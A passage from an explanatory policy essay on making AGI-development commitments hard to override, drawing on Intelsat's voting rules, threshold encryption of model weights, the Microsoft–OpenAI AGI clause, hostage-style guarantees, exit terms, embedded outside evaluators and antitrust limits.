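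A fallback rule kept the Europeans from blocking some of these decisions forever. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days on a budget category, a large contract, a launch or the type of satellite for global coverage, Comsat needed only 8.5 votes beyond its own. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5. New members could later take up to 17 percent of the total, which would shrink every founder's share proportionally. Comsat would still have kept at least 50.6 percent, but its three likely allies would have fallen to about 7.1, so it would also have needed a newcomer's support.

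Comsat managed the system from day to day but needed the committee's approval for large contracts and launches. Forethought notes that Comsat had ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the members signed, and the agreement exempted contracts that Comsat had already made. A dominant party can avoid needing its partners' approval for a decision by making it before the venture begins. An AI developer could do this by joining a venture with a finished model.

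The permanent agreement, which members began signing in 1971, went further. Under United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), each member's votes depended on how much it used the satellites, but no governor on the new board could cast more than 40 percent, and any excess was split equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with at least two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their votes. A member at the cap could therefore no longer block a decision alone. The other governors' 60 percent fell short of two-thirds, but they could still pass a decision by the second route if no more than two of them sided with that member.

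In the invented venture, the same cap would cut A's share of the votes to 40 percent and redistribute the excess 20 points, raising B to 35 percent and C to 25. B and C could then outvote A on decisions taken by simple majority. But where a decision required two-thirds, A would now need B, because A and C together would have only 65 percent. C would therefore have less influence over that decision than before, despite having more votes.

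Physical control changed more slowly than votes. The members owned the satellites in proportion to what they had paid under the interim agreements, and Intelsat itself owned them from 1973. Comsat remained manager under a six-year contract. A director general who answered to the board was to take charge of all management by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat until its contract ended.

The United States accepted all this partly because it had promised to renegotiate in exchange for a quick agreement in 1964. Everyone had expected its technological lead to shrink. The members had aimed to have the new arrangements in force by 1 January 1970, but the old ones continued until the new ones were ready in February 1973, so the United States kept its majority for three extra years.

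### Intelsat as a model for an international AI project

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that Intelsat is a promising model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. It recommends considering a small group of founders, interim agreements that they can sign quickly, and weighted voting, with supermajorities required for important decisions. Intelsat achieved global coverage five years after its founding, and its committee made most decisions unanimously.

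Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) presents a later, more specific design as unfinished work. A small group of democracies would found the project, and the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Members would ban training the most advanced models outside the project, and control over the computers and models would be distributed among them. The United States could win every simple-majority vote alone, so its partners' influence would depend on which decisions required a larger majority. If a decision required two-thirds, the United States would need the support of partners holding another 14.7 percent of the votes.

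Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant state will share control of a valuable technology when it wants partners, but weaker evidence that it will obey a vote against something it badly wants. The unanimous decisions may show that the supermajority rules made members compromise, or that the members mostly wanted the same thing. None of those decisions had to stop the United States from gaining a military advantage, and launching a satellite early did not endanger the public the way deploying an AI system early could.

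Forethought recognises that AGI would matter much more to armed forces than communications satellites did. It leaves enforcement to future work, including whether anyone could enforce a commitment once one member had a decisive strategic advantage. The commitment would matter most at that point, so the omission limits the model's value as a safeguard. A promise to renegotiate may also be worth less than it was in 1964, because a dominant member that expects its lead to grow has little reason to give up votes later.

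America's allies would start with more bargaining power than they had in the 1960s. TSMC in Taiwan makes advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes machines needed to produce them. The United States cannot currently replace either company, though Forethought warns that this could change if the country built up its own industry or acquired enough chips. The allies would do best to secure their rights while the United States still needs their supplies.

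### Who can physically run the model

Anyone with suitable computers and a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it responds, can run the model. If A alone has both, it can release the model even after losing the vote. A rule requiring A to get permission before a release would then work only if B and C could discover the release and persuade a court to stop it. Microsoft did not need OpenAI's help to test GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's clearance. Similarly, the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a veto over the use of the atomic bomb, but only the United States held the bomb.

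Shared-key control lets members physically enforce a vote. They encrypt the model's weights and divide the key, so the model cannot run until enough of them contribute their parts. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple method in 1979. Suppose the secret key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x, which has height 7 at x = 0. Member A receives the point (1, 10), B receives (2, 13) and C receives (3, 16). Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so no member can find the key alone. Any two members can combine their points to work out the line and find its height at x = 0, which is the key. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key.

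In this version B and C could run the model without A, which A would probably reject. The members could match their votes more closely by making 20 parts, giving 12 to A, five to B and three to C, and requiring 14 to run the model. A would then need B or C, while B and C together would have only eight parts. If running the model required 16 parts, A would need B.

The members should combine the parts of the key only inside protected hardware that checks that they have approved a run, decrypts the weights for that run and then erases the key. Otherwise, a member that assembled the key once could keep it. They also need a neutral party to hold a backup, since losing a part could shut down a service that hospitals or power companies rely on.

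Even a well-designed system has gaps:

- **Copies:** encryption protects only the copies that the members encrypt. If A's engineers kept an unencrypted copy from training, A does not need the key. Joint control therefore has to begin on the training computers, before there is a finished model to copy.
- **Retraining:** A's staff know how they built the model, and A may own enough computers to build another. It could also train a second model on the first one's answers. Shared keys make this slower and more expensive than an ordinary override, but they cannot prevent it.
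- **Physical seizure:** the state where a data centre stands can send in police or soldiers. It would not automatically obtain key parts stored abroad, but a running model's weights have to be usable by the machine, and a skilled team might extract them. Spreading the computers over several countries leaves less for one state to seize, usually at some cost in speed.

Keys also control whether a model runs, but not what its users ask it to do. Members that approve its use for medical research still need some way to detect other uses. But shared control is much better than a vote that A can ignore, because A would have to steal, rebuild or seize something to get around it, and its partners would be more likely to notice.

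### The AGI clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract

Members can also agree in advance that their rights will change if a particular event occurs. Such a trigger clause can protect a commitment that will become harder to keep later. The best-known example in AI was in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, which originally excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence and let the board of OpenAI's nonprofit decide when the company had achieved it. The nonprofit could therefore, in principle, deny OpenAI's largest investor the most powerful models.

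OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves much to judgment. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial definition, involving systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. A model could become dangerous long before it became that profitable. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to declare AGI early, while Microsoft had a reason to dispute the declaration.

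In October 2025 the companies revised the clause so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI (Microsoft, 2025). This was a sensible way to address the conflict of interest, but the nonprofit's board lost the final say. The revision also made the declaration matter less, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails."

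Verification by the panel would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and, unless they had already expired in 2030, its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that Microsoft became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI. If it used OpenAI's technology before AGI was declared, it had to stay within limits on computing power, but these were well above the scale of existing training systems. The clause now served mainly to divide money and technology, and it no longer kept the most powerful models from Microsoft.

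On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that the AGI definition and process were unchanged, according to software developer Simon Willison's history of the AGI clause. Two months later they removed the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and that OpenAI will pay Microsoft royalties through 2030.

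No public evidence shows that Microsoft forced OpenAI to accept these changes. OpenAI gained the right to sell its products through any cloud company. This may protect its independence better than the clause did, because a developer with several suppliers can more easily refuse one of them. But the public had no part in either revision, even though it had the most to lose from a careless release of AGI.

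A safety trigger would need an event that outsiders can observe, such as a model completing a specified hacking task without help. An independent body should judge whether the event has occurred, and the consequence should follow automatically. In the invented venture, success at the task could raise the number of key parts required from 14 to 18, so that A would need both partners. Deleting the clause should require the consent of someone outside the venture, because a dominant party has the most to gain from deleting it just before the event occurs.

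### Mutual hostages

Members can also secure a promise by exchanging hostages, which are assets they forfeit if they break it. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson models a supplier that can lower its costs by building equipment useful mainly for one buyer's order, but that loses this investment if the buyer cancels. The investment is safe if the buyer posts a hostage of equal value. The buyer will then take the goods unless it values them at less than they cost to produce, and the supplier can charge less because it bears less risk.

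Williamson also noted that the member holding a hostage may be tempted to invent a breach in order to keep it. In his example, a king who loves his two daughters equally must send one to a rival's court as a hostage. He should send the less beautiful one, because the rival will be less tempted to keep her. A good hostage is therefore worth much more to the member that gives it than to the member that holds it.

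Suppose A expects to gain $30 million by releasing the model before the test is complete, and it deposits $40 million that it will lose if it does so. The deposit deters A only if A thinks the chance of losing the money is above 75 percent. If A thinks the chance is 50 percent, the deposit would have to be more than $60 million. Paying the forfeited money to B would give B a reason to accuse A falsely. The members could instead have an arbitrator decide whether A broke its commitment and send the money to an unrelated charity.

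A cash deposit that is large enough today may also be too small when the model earns five times as much. Equal deposits are unfair too, because a sum that A would barely notice might ruin C. Williamson's study of petroleum exchanges suggests a better arrangement. Rival Canadian oil companies supplied one another with fuel in different regions, so a company that cut off a rival risked losing its own supplies elsewhere. In an AI venture, B might make chips that A needs while A provided computing power to B. Both supplies would probably become more valuable as the models did. This protection would weaken if A stockpiled enough chips or built its own factory, so the members would need to watch for both.

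A hostage protects the public only if A forfeits it by breaking the safety promise. Otherwise, B and C might use their supplies to bargain for a larger share of the profits and then let A skip the test.

### What a departing member must be able to take

A member that can leave and continue its work is harder to override, because the dominant party would lose the member's contribution if it left. A right to resign is not enough on its own. Intelsat's interim agreement let a member withdraw on three months' notice, but the member still owed its share of future costs from existing contracts, and the committee set the amount if the two sides could not agree. The remaining members took over the departing member's quota, and the article on withdrawal did not entitle the departing member to a satellite or a refund.

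Members also could not easily use Intelsat's inventions to compete with it. They could normally use inventions from jointly funded work without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own system or its successor. Forethought reports that European governments had considered threatening to build a rival network in the original negotiations, but realised their technology was not good enough. A right to leave would have done little for them until their technology improved.

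If B leaves the invented venture because A wants to abandon the test, it needs enough to keep its own promise elsewhere:

- a lasting licence to the methods, software and data it helped pay for, including permission to use them in a new venture
- the test results and safety records, so that B's staff do not have to rediscover known dangers
- computing power for a transition period of perhaps a year or two, at a price fixed beforehand
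- the freedom to hire back its own researchers and take out the value of its investment, after paying a capped share of existing costs

Whether B should also take the weights is harder to decide. If B leaves without them, it may need years to catch up, and A will not take its threat to leave seriously. But a right to take the weights could let a careless member leave and release a model that the others had refused to approve. The members could instead let B keep using the model in a neutral data centre, under the same testing rules as before and with unencrypted copies forbidden. This gives B less independence than a copy would, but it prevents a member from escaping the safety commitment by leaving.

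A's exit needs stricter terms. If A can leave with the computers and the only complete copy of the model, it can end the venture whenever it loses a vote. A should have to keep supplying computing power while B and C find a replacement, and the commitment to test the existing model should continue after A leaves.

Exit can also harm the public. Once B leaves, C may be the only member willing to object, and A may control enough of the remaining votes to do as it likes. The agreement could reduce this risk by requiring the remaining members to publish B's reasons for leaving and to suspend releases until an outside body has reviewed them.

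### Pledges to embed outside evaluators

Competing developers can make parallel promises without forming a joint venture. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine models during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic committed to this step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that it was a great idea and "we will do the same," according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

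Anthropic was the first to grant such access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive it and would publish its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. It adds that Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

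These are fairly strong terms, especially since Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of three tiers, which requires evaluators to get the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November and presented them as fulfilling the White House accord of 29 September, in which companies voluntarily promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements did not give the employee-level access Altman had promised. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI replaced a demanding promise with an easier one without saying so. He later wrote,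 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that neither company was providing full employee-like access, because both had intellectual property to protect.

Staff who talk to evaluators also need protection. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. The public evidence does not show who was right, but employees who fear dismissal will tell an evaluator less. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

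Evaluators with METR's access would probably expose a broken safety commitment. If an investor made Anthropic release a model after two weeks of a six-week test, METR's staff could see that the test was incomplete. They might not discover who had ordered the release, because a risk-assessment team's level of access doesn't cover board discussions, and an investor's threat might appear only in a director's messages or a lawyer's privileged advice. The public would then know that Anthropic had broken its promise, but not whether an investor had forced it to or it had changed its own mind.

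The evaluators cannot prevent the release directly because they have no vote and no part of a key. They may deter it by making a penalty more likely, but only if someone, such as a court, regulator or large customer, will impose one. A report published three months after the release may help punish the investor, but it cannot protect people from the model in the meantime.

The companies also choose their evaluators, and nobody has settled who should pay for the work in the long run. An investor that controls a company could press it to end the arrangement or choose a less demanding evaluator. To make the pledge harder to override, a company could sign a multi-year contract that it cannot end early without an outside body's consent, and promise not to release a model until the evaluators confirm that the test is complete. That promise would give the evaluators a veto over releases, which they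 may not want and which would require more public scrutiny of them.

### What antitrust law allows competitors to agree

Anthropic and OpenAI made separate pledges, so neither has an obvious remedy if the other gives its evaluators less access. A binding agreement to complete the same tests before release would be stronger, and would reduce the kind of undercutting that weakened AI suppliers' limits on military use. But American antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree to.

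The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon would probably be lawful, because it need not affect prices or output. Agreeing to hold back new models is much riskier, because it limits what customers can buy, and a safety motive would not be enough to justify it. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that Congress, not the engineers, should decide whether competition was harmful.

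Antitrust law gives members of a joint venture somewhat more freedom to coordinate. Members building one model together must make some joint decisions about it, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the antitrust damages a registered research venture may face. The Act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict how members sell their own separate products. If the members also agreed to delay models they had developed independently, the venture would not protect them from antitrust liability.

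Congress could require every developer to finish a test before release, or exempt a carefully defined safety agreement from antitrust law. Amodei's second step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, allows government involvement where necessary. Embedding evaluators raises fewer legal problems because it doesn't restrict when anyone can release a model. For the same reason, it cannot by itself stop an override.
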